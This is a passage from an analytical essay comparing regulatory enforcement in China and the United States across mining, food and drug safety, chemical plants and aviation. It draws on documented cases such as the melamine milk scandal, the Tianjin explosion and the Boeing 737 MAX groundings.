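It is very likely that Chinese mines became much safer and that the official figures exaggerate how safe they are. Suppose that officials reported every death in 2001 and hid nine out of ten in 2019. The true rate in 2019 would then have been 0.8 deaths per million tons instead of 0.08, still about 80 percent lower than in 2001. Officials certainly hid deaths in the early years too, so the real fall would be larger. The yearly changes in the official figures are much less reliable, especially where a province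 reported deaths just under its ceiling or an accident's death toll was just under a reporting threshold. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from inspection, because the government closed small mines during the same years.

### State and federal inspectors in the United States

Local enforcement causes trouble in pluralist states as well. The United States allows an unusually good comparison because a 1970 law lets each state use its own workplace inspectors instead of federal ones, provided its program is at least as effective. Twenty-one states inspect private firms themselves, under rules that differ little from the federal ones. Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* compares the two groups using construction data from 1987 to 1998.

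State inspectors visited large construction firms more often than federal inspectors did but punished them less. They cited an average of 0.46 serious violations per inspection, compared with 1.02 for federal inspectors, and collected about $20 in fines per worker per inspection, compared with $71. When Morantz compared firms with similar violations and inspection records, state inspectors were still less likely to collect a fine, and their fines were smaller. Critics of local control would predict this, since a state that wants to attract employers has a reason to be lenient.

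The injury figures are harder to interpret. Injuries that kept people off work or restricted what they could do were about 7 to 15 percent more common in states that ran their own inspections. But deaths were less common there, at 15.1 per 100,000 construction workers compared with 17.9 under federal inspectors, and the difference remained after Morantz adjusted for other characteristics of the states. Firms facing larger federal fines may have underreported injuries, which would make federal enforcement look better than it was. Or state inspections may have been better at preventing deaths. Almost 6 percent of state inspections were at least the sixth at that site, compared with 0.5 percent of federal ones, and repeated visits to a few dangerous firms could prevent fatal accidents without producing many fines.

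Because states chose their own system, other differences between them could affect the comparison, although Morantz found little sign that the states with their own inspectors had been friendlier to business. The results at least show that weaker penalties do not always mean more deaths. The count of deaths was also better than in the Chinese studies, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal agency that does not inspect workplaces, compiled it from several kinds of records, and no governor's promotion depended on the total. The federal government could also step in when a state failed. After a fire at a chicken plant in North Carolina killed 25 workers in 1991, federal inspectors shared responsibility for enforcement there, which they formally gave up in 1995.

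In the United States, federal inspectors enforce federal mine safety law in every state. That did not prevent the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. The Mine Safety and Health Administration knew that the mine was dangerous. In 2009 its inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders there, and 48 times they ordered miners out of part of the mine. The law provided a harsher penalty for mines with a pattern of serious violations. But the agency counted only violations that were legally final, and operators could delay a final ruling by contesting a violation. A computer error also left Upper Big Branch off a list of mines due for a warning.

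The agency's investigators later found that the mine's operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had warned miners underground when inspectors arrived. It had also recorded hazards in an internal book and left them out of the official one. Chinese mines used the same kinds of deception. But the company could not hide the 29 deaths, and the agency, the state, a panel appointed by the governor and the miners' union each published an investigation. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, agreed to a settlement of $209 million. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate safety standards, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. Openness exposed the safety failures thoroughly, but only after the explosion. An outside panel that reviewed the agency's own conduct concluded that timely enforcement might have prevented it.

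### Mine safety in the 2020s

On official figures, Chinese coal mining went from nearly 50 times as deadly per ton as American mining in 2007 to a little over twice as deadly in 2021. China's regulator reported 178 coal mine deaths in 2021, or 0.044 per million tons, while American mines had 10, or about 0.02 per million tons. Some of the remaining gap exists because the United States digs a larger share of its coal from surface mines, which are generally safer than underground ones. Undercounting of deaths in China, however, makes the gap look smaller than it is.

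Large accidents and cover-ups have continued in China. In a single week of 2019, officials or mine operators hid or misreported at least four major accidents that killed 21 people in total. In February 2023 the collapse of an open-pit mine in Inner Mongolia killed 53. The State Council responded to the continuing accidents with new coal mine safety regulations, which took effect in May 2024.

In the United States, the most recent dispute is about silica dust, a slower danger that can give miners a fatal lung disease. In April 2024 the federal mine agency halved the amount of silica it allows in the air and gave coal mines a year to comply. In April 2025, days before the deadline, a federal appeals court put the rule on hold after industry groups sued, and the agency postponed enforcement.

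## Who catches unsafe food and medicines, and how fast?

The victims of a mine explosion are in one place, but unsafe food and medicines injure people in many places, often with symptoms that look like ordinary illness. A doctor may treat one child for kidney stones without knowing that a hospital in the next province has treated ten. To stop the harm, someone has to connect these cases and then someone has to act on the warning.

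The known scandals can show how warnings travelled once they existed, but not how many dangers nobody noticed.

### Contaminated baby milk

In January 2003 a hospital in Fuyang, a city in the poor province of Anhui, admitted a baby with a swollen head and a wasted body. The cause was infant formula with far too little protein, which killed at least twelve babies. The city's market regulator began receiving complaints in May but did nothing until late December, after the press had reported on the sales. On 19 April 2004 state television broadcast the story nationally, and the premier sent investigators the next day.

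Tam and Yang (2005), in *Food Safety and the Development of Regulatory Institutions in China*, attribute much of the delay to divided responsibility and financial incentives. At least six national agencies regulated food. Fuyang's health bureau had a list of substandard brands but did not share it with the bureau that policed the shops, and each bureau later blamed another. The bureaus also depended on fines and licence fees, so they lost income if they shut down a lawbreaker. In June 2003 the quality inspectors identified a producer whose formula had killed at least one infant, fined him a modest sum and let him keep operating until April 2004.

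The next milk scandal was far larger. Inspectors usually check milk for protein by measuring its nitrogen. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is rich in nitrogen, so milk dealers could add water and melamine and still pass the test. Sanlu, a big formula maker in the city of Shijiazhuang, was receiving complaints about sick babies by December 2007. *The Melamine Incident* dates the first death to 1 May 2008. In July, Gansu province told the health ministry that more babies had kidney problems and that most had drunk Sanlu formula.

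Sanlu's own tests confirmed melamine on 1 August, and the company told the city government the next day, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened. The city waited 38 days, until 9 September, to inform the province. The Chinese public might have waited longer without New Zealand's intervention. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy cooperative that owned 43 percent of Sanlu, pressed for a public recall but at first worked through local officials. Prime Minister Helen Clark heard of the problem on 5 September and had her government tell Beijing directly. A Shanghai newspaper named Sanlu on 11 September, and the company announced a recall that day.

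Melamine in infant formula made about 300,000 children in China ill, put more than 50,000 in hospital and killed six. Investigators found it in formula from 22 manufacturers. In 2009 China executed two people, one who made and sold melamine powder and one who sold tainted milk. *Global infant formula* calls them executives, but neither ran a milk company. The chairwoman of Sanlu, one of the manufacturers, received a life sentence, and several officials lost their posts, including the party secretary of Sanlu's home city. Tainted powder was on sale again in 2010, according to *The Clinical Profile and Prognosis of Chinese Children with Melamine-Induced Kidney Disease*.

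The United States has also been slow to act on a warning about infant formula. In October 2021 a former employee at Abbott's factory in Sturgis, Michigan, sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a complaint alleging falsified records. The agency's senior officials did not see it until February 2022, partly because of problems in the mailroom. Inspectors found Cronobacter, a bacterium that can kill newborns, and Abbott recalled the formula on 17 February. Four babies who had drunk formula from the factory had fallen ill and two of them had died, although genetic tests did not match their infections to the factory. The factory's shutdown caused a national shortage.

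The FDA took about four months to go from warning to recall. Officials in Shijiazhuang stayed silent for less time than that, but they had a laboratory result, while the FDA had only an allegation. The two countries differed more in what happened next. Congress published the complaint and questioned the FDA's commissioner in public. In China, a court jailed Zhao Lianhai, the father of a sick child, in 2010 for organising the families of other children harmed by melamine.

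Another American formula failure followed in November 2025. California's health department supplies the only specific treatment for infant botulism, a rare paralysing illness, so it hears about cases across the country. Its staff noticed that many of the babies had drunk formula from a company called ByHeart. The company recalled two batches within a day of the FDA's call and all its formula three days later. Investigators eventually counted 51 sick babies in 19 states. None died, but some had fallen ill as early as December 2023. Officials detected the outbreak quickly once there was a cluster of cases, but the recall was sloppy, and the FDA found ByHeart tins still on sale in more than 175 shops.

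### Regulators who approve drugs

A drug regulator can stop a danger before anyone takes the medicine. West German law did not require a regulator to check a new drug's safety when the German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide without prescription in October 1957. Doctors began reporting nerve damage in 1959. On 15 November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned Grünenthal that the drug might cause birth defects. A newspaper reported the suspicion on 26 November, and the company withdrew the drug almost at once. By then it had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

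In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly sent back the application to sell thalidomide and asked for more data. The drug never reached the American market, but the company had given samples to more than a thousand doctors, and at least 17 American babies were born with defects. East Germany also kept the drug off its market because its committee of drug experts refused approval. Centralized East Germany therefore did better than pluralist West Germany because it had a competent regulator with the power to refuse.

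China set up a national drug regulator in 1998, modelled on the FDA. *Regulatory Learning and Its Discontents in China* (Yang 2013) describes how it failed under its first commissioner, Zheng Xiaoyu. The headquarters had an authorized staff of 120. One of its first jobs was to check whether drugs licensed by the provinces met national standards, but the office responsible had fewer than twenty people. In one three-month period the agency certified 147,900 drugs. If that office handled them all, each person approved more than a hundred every working day. In 2004 the agency processed 10,009 applications for new drugs. The FDA, with more than 1,700 people in its drug centre, approved 78 new drugs and 321 generics in 2002.

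Zheng also ordered every drug factory to meet international manufacturing standards by July 2004. About 1,000 passed between 1999 and 2002. As the deadline approached, he let provincial officials certify factories. They had a strong incentive to keep factories in their provinces open, and they passed nearly 5,000 within a year.

These staff shortages made it possible for companies to buy approvals. Companies paid Zheng's wife and son, and prosecutors put the bribes at 6.5 million yuan. A researcher named Gao Chun visited the agency and its predecessor 35 times between 1995 and 2003 to report fraud by drug companies, and staff at one point threatened to detain him. He sued, but a Beijing court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. Another researcher spent months in custody for reposting an essay about a company's bribes, until Zheng's own arrest changed the case. China executed Zheng in July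 2007.

Regulatory capture in the United States can be legal. In 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, with a label stating that its slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. Purdue Pharma, the manufacturer, had no clinical studies showing this. The FDA's medical reviewer, Curtis Wright, left the agency and was working for Purdue within a few years. Purdue's sales force used the label to persuade doctors that the drug was less addictive than other opioids.

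### Warnings that stopped on the way

China's drug regulator was more capable by 2018, when it inspected Changchun Changsheng, a large vaccine maker, after a tip from an insider. Inspectors found that the company had been inventing production records for its rabies vaccine, and investigators later learned that this began in 2014. The company had also sold more than 250,000 doses of a weak childhood vaccine. Regulators had found that problem in November 2017, but the provincial authorities took until July 2018 to impose a penalty of about 3.4 million yuan. An online article about the company then spread widely before censors deleted it. After that, the government raised the fine to 9.1 billion yuan, police arrested the chairwoman, and a vice-governor lost his job. Investigators reported no confirmed injuries.

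The lead poisoning at a private kindergarten in Tianshui, Gansu, is better documented because the province published an unusually detailed report, which the newspaper 重庆日报 (2025) printed in full. The principal wanted brighter food to attract parents, so from May 2024 the cooks coloured buns and cakes with paint pigments labelled inedible. One pigment was more than a fifth lead. The finished rolls contained over 2,000 times the legal limit. Of the 251 children, 247 had abnormal levels of lead in their blood.

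Several people could have caught this early. The city's Second People's Hospital found abnormal lead levels in seven of the children between May 2024 and June 2025, including one child who tested high six times in about half a year. Nobody there looked for a connection, and laboratory staff changed one child's result from 440 micrograms per litre to 103 and another's from 292 to 42. The district market regulator's quarterly food inspections were a formality, and a local inspector had accepted meals and shopping cards from the kindergarten's investor. A kitchen camera, part of a national scheme to make school kitchens visible, recorded the cooks at work.

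Local regulators and police finally received a report on 1 July 2025 (Ma and Zhou, 2025, *8 held after children found with abnormal blood lead levels*). The provincial disease control centre then tested 267 blood samples, but its results were badly wrong. Lead collects in red blood cells, which sank because staff let the samples stand for 2 hours and 40 minutes. Staff then tested only the fluid on top. According to China Digital Times, which archives censored Chinese writing, parents took their children to neighbouring Shaanxi, where tests showed much higher levels. The site's editors saved more than two dozen articles about the case, at least ten of which censors had removed.

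The poisoning came to light about eight months after the child's first high lead test. The state then moved very fast. The province took over the investigation on 12 July, published its findings eight days later and opened inquiries into 27 officials and staff, including the city's mayor and party secretary. In October 2026 a court sentenced the kindergarten's operator to life in prison and the principal to 15 years, according to AP's *China sentences six for lead-tainted kindergarten food that sickened over 200 children* (2026).

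Warnings also stall in pluralist states when people disagree about what the evidence means. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks in patients taking it as in those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA negotiated with the company over the label until April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo. Two months later an FDA scientist, David Graham, told the Senate that Vioxx might have caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and strokes in the United States, and that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. The public could read the first trial, while the parents in Tianshui had no such evidence, but Vioxx stayed on the market for four years after the trial was published.

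### Adulterants that passed the test

In 2008, both centralized China and the pluralist United States failed to stop contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had added a cheap modified form of chondroitin sulphate, a substance best known as a joint supplement. Like melamine in milk, it passed the standard test. The Chinese drug regulator had not inspected the factory that exported the ingredient to the American company Baxter, because the factory was registered as a chemical maker. The FDA had not inspected it either, because staff confused it with a similarly named factory.

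A children's hospital in St Louis noticed severe reactions among dialysis patients and alerted the authorities in January 2008. Baxter began a recall within about ten days, and chemists identified the contaminant in March. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths that might be linked to it. Nobody established who had added the chemical, and neither country convicted anyone. The hospital's report led to a quick recall, but US authorities could not punish anyone in China, where officials disputed that the contaminant had caused the deaths.

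Europe's horsemeat scandal began in late 2012, when the Food Safety Authority of Ireland ran DNA tests on supermarket beef products and found that horse made up 29 percent of the meat in one burger. The agency repeated the tests and published the results on 15 January 2013, although beef is one of Ireland's main exports. Other governments then tested more than 4,000 products and found horse DNA in nearly 5 percent of them. A British court jailed one trader for four and a half years in 2017, and a French court jailed others in 2019. The meat posed little danger, so the case is better evidence about fraud than about safety. Detection also depended on choosing the right test, since no European regulator had been routinely checking beef for horse.

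### Does severe punishment make up for weak detection?

In theory, harsh sentences can be a cheap substitute for inspectors. In a 1968 model, the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a gamble in which the expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. Under this model, a milk dealer who gains 100,000 yuan by adulterating a batch will stop if he faces a 10 percent chance of losing more than 1 million. If the state catches only one dealer in a hundred, it can get the same effect by raising the loss to more than 10 million.

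Research on ordinary crime mostly finds that people respond much more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. The Chinese cases fit this finding, though a handful of scandals cannot prove it. Sanlu was receiving complaints within six months of Zheng's execution, but this is weak evidence because Zheng was a regulator and the milk dealers were not. The powder that reappeared in 2010 is slightly better evidence, since it was on sale within months of the melamine executions.

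The Tianshui case best shows the limits of harsh penalties. The pigments cost slightly more than the edible fruit and vegetable powders the kindergarten had tried before, and the principal ate the food too, so the people responsible do not seem to have weighed profit against prison. They were reckless and probably did not know the danger. The threat of life imprisonment does little to deter someone who does not expect to hurt anyone, but an honest inspector who checked the kitchen would have stopped them.

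Severe punishment can also weaken detection when it falls on officials. Suppose an official discovers contaminated food. Reporting it costs the official A, because superiors ask why it happened. Hiding it costs B, but only if someone else exposes it, which happens with probability q. The official hides it if

q × B < A.

Suppose someone loses 8 (A) by reporting an accident and 10 (B) if caught hiding it. On average, hiding leaves them better off whenever the chance of exposure is below 80 percent. If A is only 2, that threshold falls to 20 percent. Heavier penalties for concealment raise B and encourage honesty, while penalties for the accident itself raise A and encourage hiding.

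In the interview *China's Policy Failures*, the political scientist John Yasuda recalls a local official telling him that "once something goes wrong, we get all the blame", and that nobody praises regulators when things go right. Yasuda also asked food regulators in several towns whether they would close a factory with a 20 percent chance of a safety incident, then 40, 60 and 80 percent. They always asked whether the factory had produced bad food. Officials who expect to be punished for harm but not rewarded for preventing it have little reason to act on a risk.

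None of this makes leniency a good policy. Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about OxyContin and paid about $635 million, but none of the executives went to prison. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes again in 2020. The authorities had caught the company the first time, but the punishment was too light to change a very profitable business. Severe punishment seems to help where a state already catches offenders, and catching them is where China's food and drug regulators have most often failed.

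### Do courts work, only slowly?

The courts were slow. A criminal trial of Grünenthal's staff began in 1968 and ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay the victims 100 million marks. Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion over Vioxx in 2007, three years after the withdrawal. In 2011 an American jury awarded $625,000 in the first jury award over contaminated heparin. Opioid litigation has taken longest. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have shielded Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, from further lawsuits. A judge approved a new settlement of about $7.4 billion in November 2025, almost thirty years after OxyContin went on sale.

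Lawsuits paid victims and forced companies to hand over internal documents that regulators and reporters had not seen. They were much worse at stopping harm in progress. Vioxx came off the market because of a clinical trial, and American opioid prescriptions kept rising for about five years after Purdue's first guilty plea. Fear of liability may prevent other disasters, but these cases don't measure that effect.

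Chinese victims have had much less access to the courts. Judges turned away most of the melamine families, who were offered a compensation scheme that paid 2,000 yuan for a mild case and 200,000 for a death. But one kind of private enforcement has grown. Since 2009 Chinese law has let buyers of unsafe food claim ten times its price, and some people make a living by hunting for violations. Their searches can turn up mislabelled packets but could not have uncovered the lead in a kindergarten's kitchen.

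### What China's reforms changed

China has reorganized its food regulators several times since the melamine scandal. A Food Safety Law replaced the hygiene law in 2009. In 2013 the government gave most food regulation to one agency, and in 2018 it merged that agency with the bodies that policed markets and product quality to form the State Administration for Market Regulation. In 2019, after the Changsheng scandal, China passed a vaccine law with much heavier penalties.

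If Tam and Yang were right to blame divided responsibility, the merger should have helped, but Yasuda thinks it did nearly the opposite. The new body oversees all consumer products, which leaves only a few people in charge of food and makes coordination harder. The Tianshui case supports the doubts about mergers, because one district bureau was clearly responsible for food safety in the kindergarten and its inspections were still worthless.

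In *Why Food Safety Fails in China*, Yasuda (2015) blames scale more than corruption or local obstruction. China has more than 240 million farmers and about a million food processors, and rules that the smallest farms can follow are too loose for a national market. Yasuda examines four attempts to manage this problem and judges them all failures: coordinating bodies, enforcement campaigns, model production zones, and separate rules for different kinds of producer.

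If scale is the cause, regime type matters less than it seems, and a democratic China would have many of the same problems. Yasuda's best evidence is that the food China exports is much safer than what it sells at home. The export sector is small, and its firms can choose their farms. But Japanese buyers and regulators also send their own inspectors to those farms, who do not answer to a Chinese mayor. Independent inspection could therefore explain the safer exports about as well as scale does. It is hard to blame scale for Tianshui, since the food came from one kitchen.

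Yasuda believes conditions have improved since 2008, because companies now take more responsibility for their suppliers and consumers know more. The state also responds to scandals with new rules. In July 2024 the newspaper *Beijing News* reported that tanker lorries were carrying fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between. In September 2025 the legislature amended the Food Safety Law to require permits for carrying cooking oil in tankers. After the lead exposure in Tianshui, local governments across the country began inspecting kindergartens (Zou 2025, *Lead exposure prompts school food safety inspections*). Yasuda says, however, that earlier crackdowns on unsafe food soon died down.

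The table lists the cases by the year each began. The delay is the time from the first known warning to public disclosure, or to the product's withdrawal if the warning was already public.

| Case | Who found the danger | Delay | Recall or other response | Punishment | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, West Germany, 1957 | Doctors | 11 days after Lenz's warning; about two years after reports of nerve damage | Withdrawn almost at once | No verdict; settlement | None on this scale |
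| Thalidomide, United States, 1960 | FDA reviewer, before sale | None | Never approved | None | None |
| OxyContin, United States, 1996 | Doctors, police, reporters | About four years | Reformulated in 2010, still sold | Fines and settlements; no executive jailed | Second guilty plea, 2020 |
| Drug approvals under Zheng, China, 1998 | Company researcher, ignored | Over ten years | Regulator reorganised | Zheng executed | Faked vaccine records, 2014–18 |
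| Vioxx, United States, 1999 | Clinical trials | Four years to withdrawal | Withdrawn worldwide | $4.85 billion settlement | None on this scale |
| Fuyang formula, China, 2003 | Hospital, families, press | 15 months to national news | 54 firms told to stop production | Fines, then arrests | Melamine, 2008 |
| Melamine milk, China, 2007 | Parents, doctors, company tests | Nine months | About 9,000 tons recalled | Two executions, life for Sanlu's chairwoman | Tainted powder, 2010 |
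| Heparin, China and United States, 2007 | American hospital | Weeks | Recalled | No convictions | None known |
| Horsemeat, Europe, 2012 | Irish regulator | Two months | Products withdrawn across Europe | Prison terms of up to four and a half years | 65 arrests in a Spanish-led case, 2017 |
| Changsheng vaccines, China, 2014 | Insider | Four years after the fraud began | Recalled | 9.1 billion yuan fine, arrests | None known on this scale |
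| Abbott formula, United States, 2021 | Former employee | Four months | Recalled; national shortage | Court-supervised safety plan | ByHeart, 2025 |
| ByHeart formula, United States, 2023 | California health department | Days after the cluster appeared; almost two years after the first illness | Recalled, but tins stayed on sale | Lawsuits | Too early to say |
| Tianshui kindergarten, China, 2024 | Hospital tests, then parents | About eight months | Kindergarten taken over; national inspections | Life, 15 years and shorter terms | Too early to say |

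## Why does China do better in aviation and nuclear power than in chemical plants?

Between August 2010 and March 2022, no Chinese airliner had a fatal crash. In the same period, explosions at one warehouse and one chemical factory in China killed about 250 people. The same party governs both industries, and neither faces an independent court or a free press, so regime type can't explain why aviation became so much safer than chemical plants.

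### A warehouse in Tianjin and a factory in Xiangshui

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 12 August 2015, a fire broke out in a dangerous goods warehouse in the port of Tianjin, near Beijing. Nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material that burns easily, had dried out inside a hot container and ignited by itself. The first fire crew to arrive asked the staff what was burning, but nobody there knew. The fire spread to 800 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer ingredient that can explode when heated. Two explosions half a minute apart killed 165 people, 99 of them firefighters, and another eight remain missing.

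The official account of the Tianjin port warehouse explosion is China's State Council's *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016). Ruihai, the private company that owned the warehouse, built it without permission on land zoned for ordinary goods. It handled dangerous goods for about two years before it got a proper licence, and for 11 months of that time it did not even have a temporary approval. One owner, Yu Xuewei, had won over a deputy director of the city's port authority with money, shopping cards, golf and dinners, and the official issued five special approvals of a kind no other company received. The other owner, Dong Shexuan, used the connections of his father, a former head of the port police.

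The port's state-owned operating company also did part of the government's work, including the first check of planning applications. One of its subsidiaries helped Ruihai by changing "dangerous goods warehouse" to "warehouse" on the application form, but left the old label on the attached drawing. The operating company's planning department noticed the mismatch and approved the application anyway.

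Inspections at Ruihai also failed. Port fire officers visited several times but never entered the customs area where the fire later started. The local safety bureau knew that the company stored dangerous chemicals but still supervised it as an ordinary business. A week before the explosion, Ruihai passed a special safety inspection held ahead of a military parade in Beijing, according to Scientific American's *Firm in China Chemical Blast Skirted Safety Rules*.

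The State Council's investigators of the Tianjin port explosion blamed local governments for putting development before safety, as well as overlapping responsibilities and fines too small to deter anyone. Their account is unusually frank about corruption, but their team included two of the bodies they criticised, the Tianjin government and the Ministry of Transport. Courts jailed 25 officials and 24 company managers, with sentences ranging from 18 months to a suspended death sentence (The Maritime Executive, *49 Sentenced to Jail Over Tianjin Port Explosion*, 2016). The investigators recommended only demotions and demerits for the vice-mayors and vice-ministers they held responsible.

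Officials in Tianjin had mostly avoided looking for safety problems, while those in Xiangshui, a county in Jiangsu province, looked repeatedly but did not stop the danger. On 21 March 2019, an explosion at Xiangshui's Tianjiayi chemical factory killed 78 people. Xinhua's *Cause of deadly chemical plant blast in East China revealed* (2019) reports that the explosion began when chemical waste, which the company had stored illegally for years, ignited by itself.

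Caixin's *Xiangshui Chemical Factory's Recipe for Disaster* (2019) lists the warnings. The county's environmental bureau had fined the factory 1.72 million yuan over three years. In early 2018 a national inspection team found 13 hazards, including missing emergency shut-off valves on tanks of benzene and methanol. Inspectors later ordered the company to clear its hazardous waste by the end of 2018, but it did not. A court had already convicted the general manager, Zhang Qinyue, of overseeing illegal waste dumping in 2017, and he was running the factory while on probation.

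Enforcement at other plants may have made the factory more dangerous. Environmental inspections had closed some of them, which raised the price of the factory's main product, so Zhang increased production. A crackdown that closes some plants raises the profits of any that keep breaking the rules.

The factory expected another inspection on the day of the explosion. Workers diluted the waste water and scrubbed the drains where they usually dumped liquid waste in secret. County inspectors were in a conference room 450 metres away when the waste exploded, and the blast blinded one of them.

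Within three days of the explosion, at least 16 provinces or cities had begun checking their chemical plants, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's latest chemical plant explosion was avoidable*. In November the State Council ordered a nationwide inspection and a special campaign in Jiangsu, according to China Daily's *Producers of chemicals to face inspection* (2019). Courts sentenced 53 people, including 15 public servants whom prosecutors had charged with negligence and bribery, according to the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone. But the industrial park had seen accidents before, and investigators criticised local officials and company bosses for leaving known problems unsolved (*‘I knew it was a time bomb’*, a newspaper report from that week). Investigators of a later chemical plant explosion in East China again found superficial hazard inspections and illegal production. They recommended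 criminal investigations of ten people and discipline for 49 others, according to JOIFF's *Explosion at East China Chemical Plant Deemed Major Safety Liability Incident*.

### Texas City, West and an investigator without powers

The United States has also had deadly chemical accidents after clear warnings. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people working in and around temporary offices nearby. BP had cut budgets at the refinery despite warnings about its condition. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, had not done a planned in-depth inspection at any refinery in the previous ten years. BP pleaded guilty to a federal crime and paid $50 million, but nobody went to prison. In 2009 OSHA proposed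 another $87 million in fines, mostly because BP had not fixed hazards it had promised to fix after the explosion.

The accident in the town of West, Texas, resembled Tianjin on a smaller scale. On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertilizer company set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people. Twelve of them were firefighters and others who had come to help and did not understand that the building might explode. Houses, a school and a nursing home stood nearby. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. The company did not have to bribe officials to operate this way, because Texas had no statewide fire code and the main federal accident prevention rules did not cover ammonium nitrate.

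The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency with about 50 employees, investigated both accidents. It publishes its findings on why chemical accidents happen. It cannot issue rules or fines, so it sends recommendations to companies, regulators and industry bodies. Most of its roughly 1,000 recommendations have led to changes, but some of the most important have not. After West, the board asked OSHA to tighten its rules on ammonium nitrate fertilizer, and OSHA has not done so. The Environmental Protection Agency rewrote its accident prevention rule in 2017, 2019 and 2024 without adding ammonium nitrate to the list of chemicals it covers.

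The board has an advantage over China's investigators because it does not inspect plants, so it has no failed inspections of its own to excuse. But in 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work. Congress had rejected the same proposal several times during Trump's first term.

Serious accidents have continued in both countries. In May 2025 an explosion at a pesticide factory in Gaomi, in Shandong province, killed at least five people. In October 2025 an explosion at a military explosives plant in Tennessee killed 16. State inspectors had fined the Tennessee company $7,200 in 2019 after workers had seizures from exposure to an explosive. These cases do not show which country's plants are safer on average, because China has the world's largest chemical industry and nobody has a reliable accident rate for either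 country.

### How flying in China became safe

China's airlines once had a poor safety record. Crashes in November 1992 and June 1994 killed 141 and 160 people, and two crashes within a month of each other killed 241 in 2002. The journalist James Fallows describes in *China Airborne* (2012) how Chinese officials worked with American regulators and Boeing to improve it. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the national regulator, based many of its rules on American ones.

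Until 2002 the CAAC also owned the airlines it regulated. That year the government moved them into separate state companies, which left the CAAC mainly with regulation. Its inspectors work for regional offices that answer to Beijing, so a mayor who wants more flights to the city cannot tell them to be lenient with an airline. The inspectors in Tianjin and Xiangshui mostly worked for the city or the county.

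Chinese airlines also needed foreign approval, because they bought or leased most of their aircraft from abroad and wanted to fly to American and European cities. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines properly, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, also audits national regulators.

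Violations are also easier to detect in aviation than in chemicals. Chinese airliners carry recorders that show whether a pilot landed too hard or approached too steeply, and airlines analyse the data after flights. Airlines often punish pilots for these deviations, which may discourage them from reporting their own mistakes. But a pilot cannot alter the data before an inspection, while a factory manager can hide waste from county inspectors.

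The CAAC has punished even the national flag carrier, Air China. In July 2018 a co-pilot on an Air China flight tried to hide the vapour from his e-cigarette and switched off the wrong equipment, which reduced the cabin's air supply and forced an emergency descent. Although nobody was hurt, the CAAC cancelled the pilots' licences and cut the airline's Boeing 737 flying by 10 percent. It also imposed a fine of 50,000 yuan, but the lost flights cost the airline far more. The county's fines at Xiangshui were larger, but they never stopped production for long.

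Chinese pilots and airlines have cheated too. In 2010 Chinese media reported that a CAAC inquiry had found about 200 pilots with false flying histories. The report followed a crash that August that killed 44 people and was China's last fatal airline accident until 2022.

The long period without crashes is unlikely to be luck. Chinese airlines made about 40 million flights in those eleven and a half years. Worldwide, there was roughly one fatal airline accident for every three or four million flights, a rate at which China would have had ten or more. Its young fleet of Western-built jets explains part of the difference. US passenger airlines, which mostly flew similar aircraft, had two fatal accidents in the same period, each killing one passenger.

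### The 737 MAX and the advantage of acting first

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189. The next morning China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, ordered Chinese airlines to ground all 96 of their MAX aircraft by 6 p.m., citing similarities between the crashes. The American regulator, the FAA, said that day that the aircraft was still safe to fly. European regulators grounded it on 12 March, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths.

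The FAA had known more about the danger than the CAAC had. In both crashes, software pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. After the Indonesian crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected the software. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

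The approval process had been weak from the start. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, because the agency cannot match the company's engineering staff. Delegation gives the FAA expertise, but the company it is supposed to check pays the experts' salaries. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees acting for the agency had not passed on safety concerns.

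The CAAC deserves credit for grounding the MAX quickly, but it had not found the flaw. It had approved the aircraft based on the American certification and let it keep flying after the Indonesian crash. Grounding it was also easier for China than for the United States, because part of the cost fell on an American manufacturer during a trade war. China did not let the MAX carry passengers again until January 2023, two years after the United States did. A better test of the CAAC would be how it handles a suspected flaw in the C919, the Chinese-built airliner that entered service in 2023.

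In the United States, Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020, after journalists, victims' families and its own investigators exposed the failures. The reforms did not fix Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA then limited how many MAXs Boeing could build each month.

### The crash China has not explained

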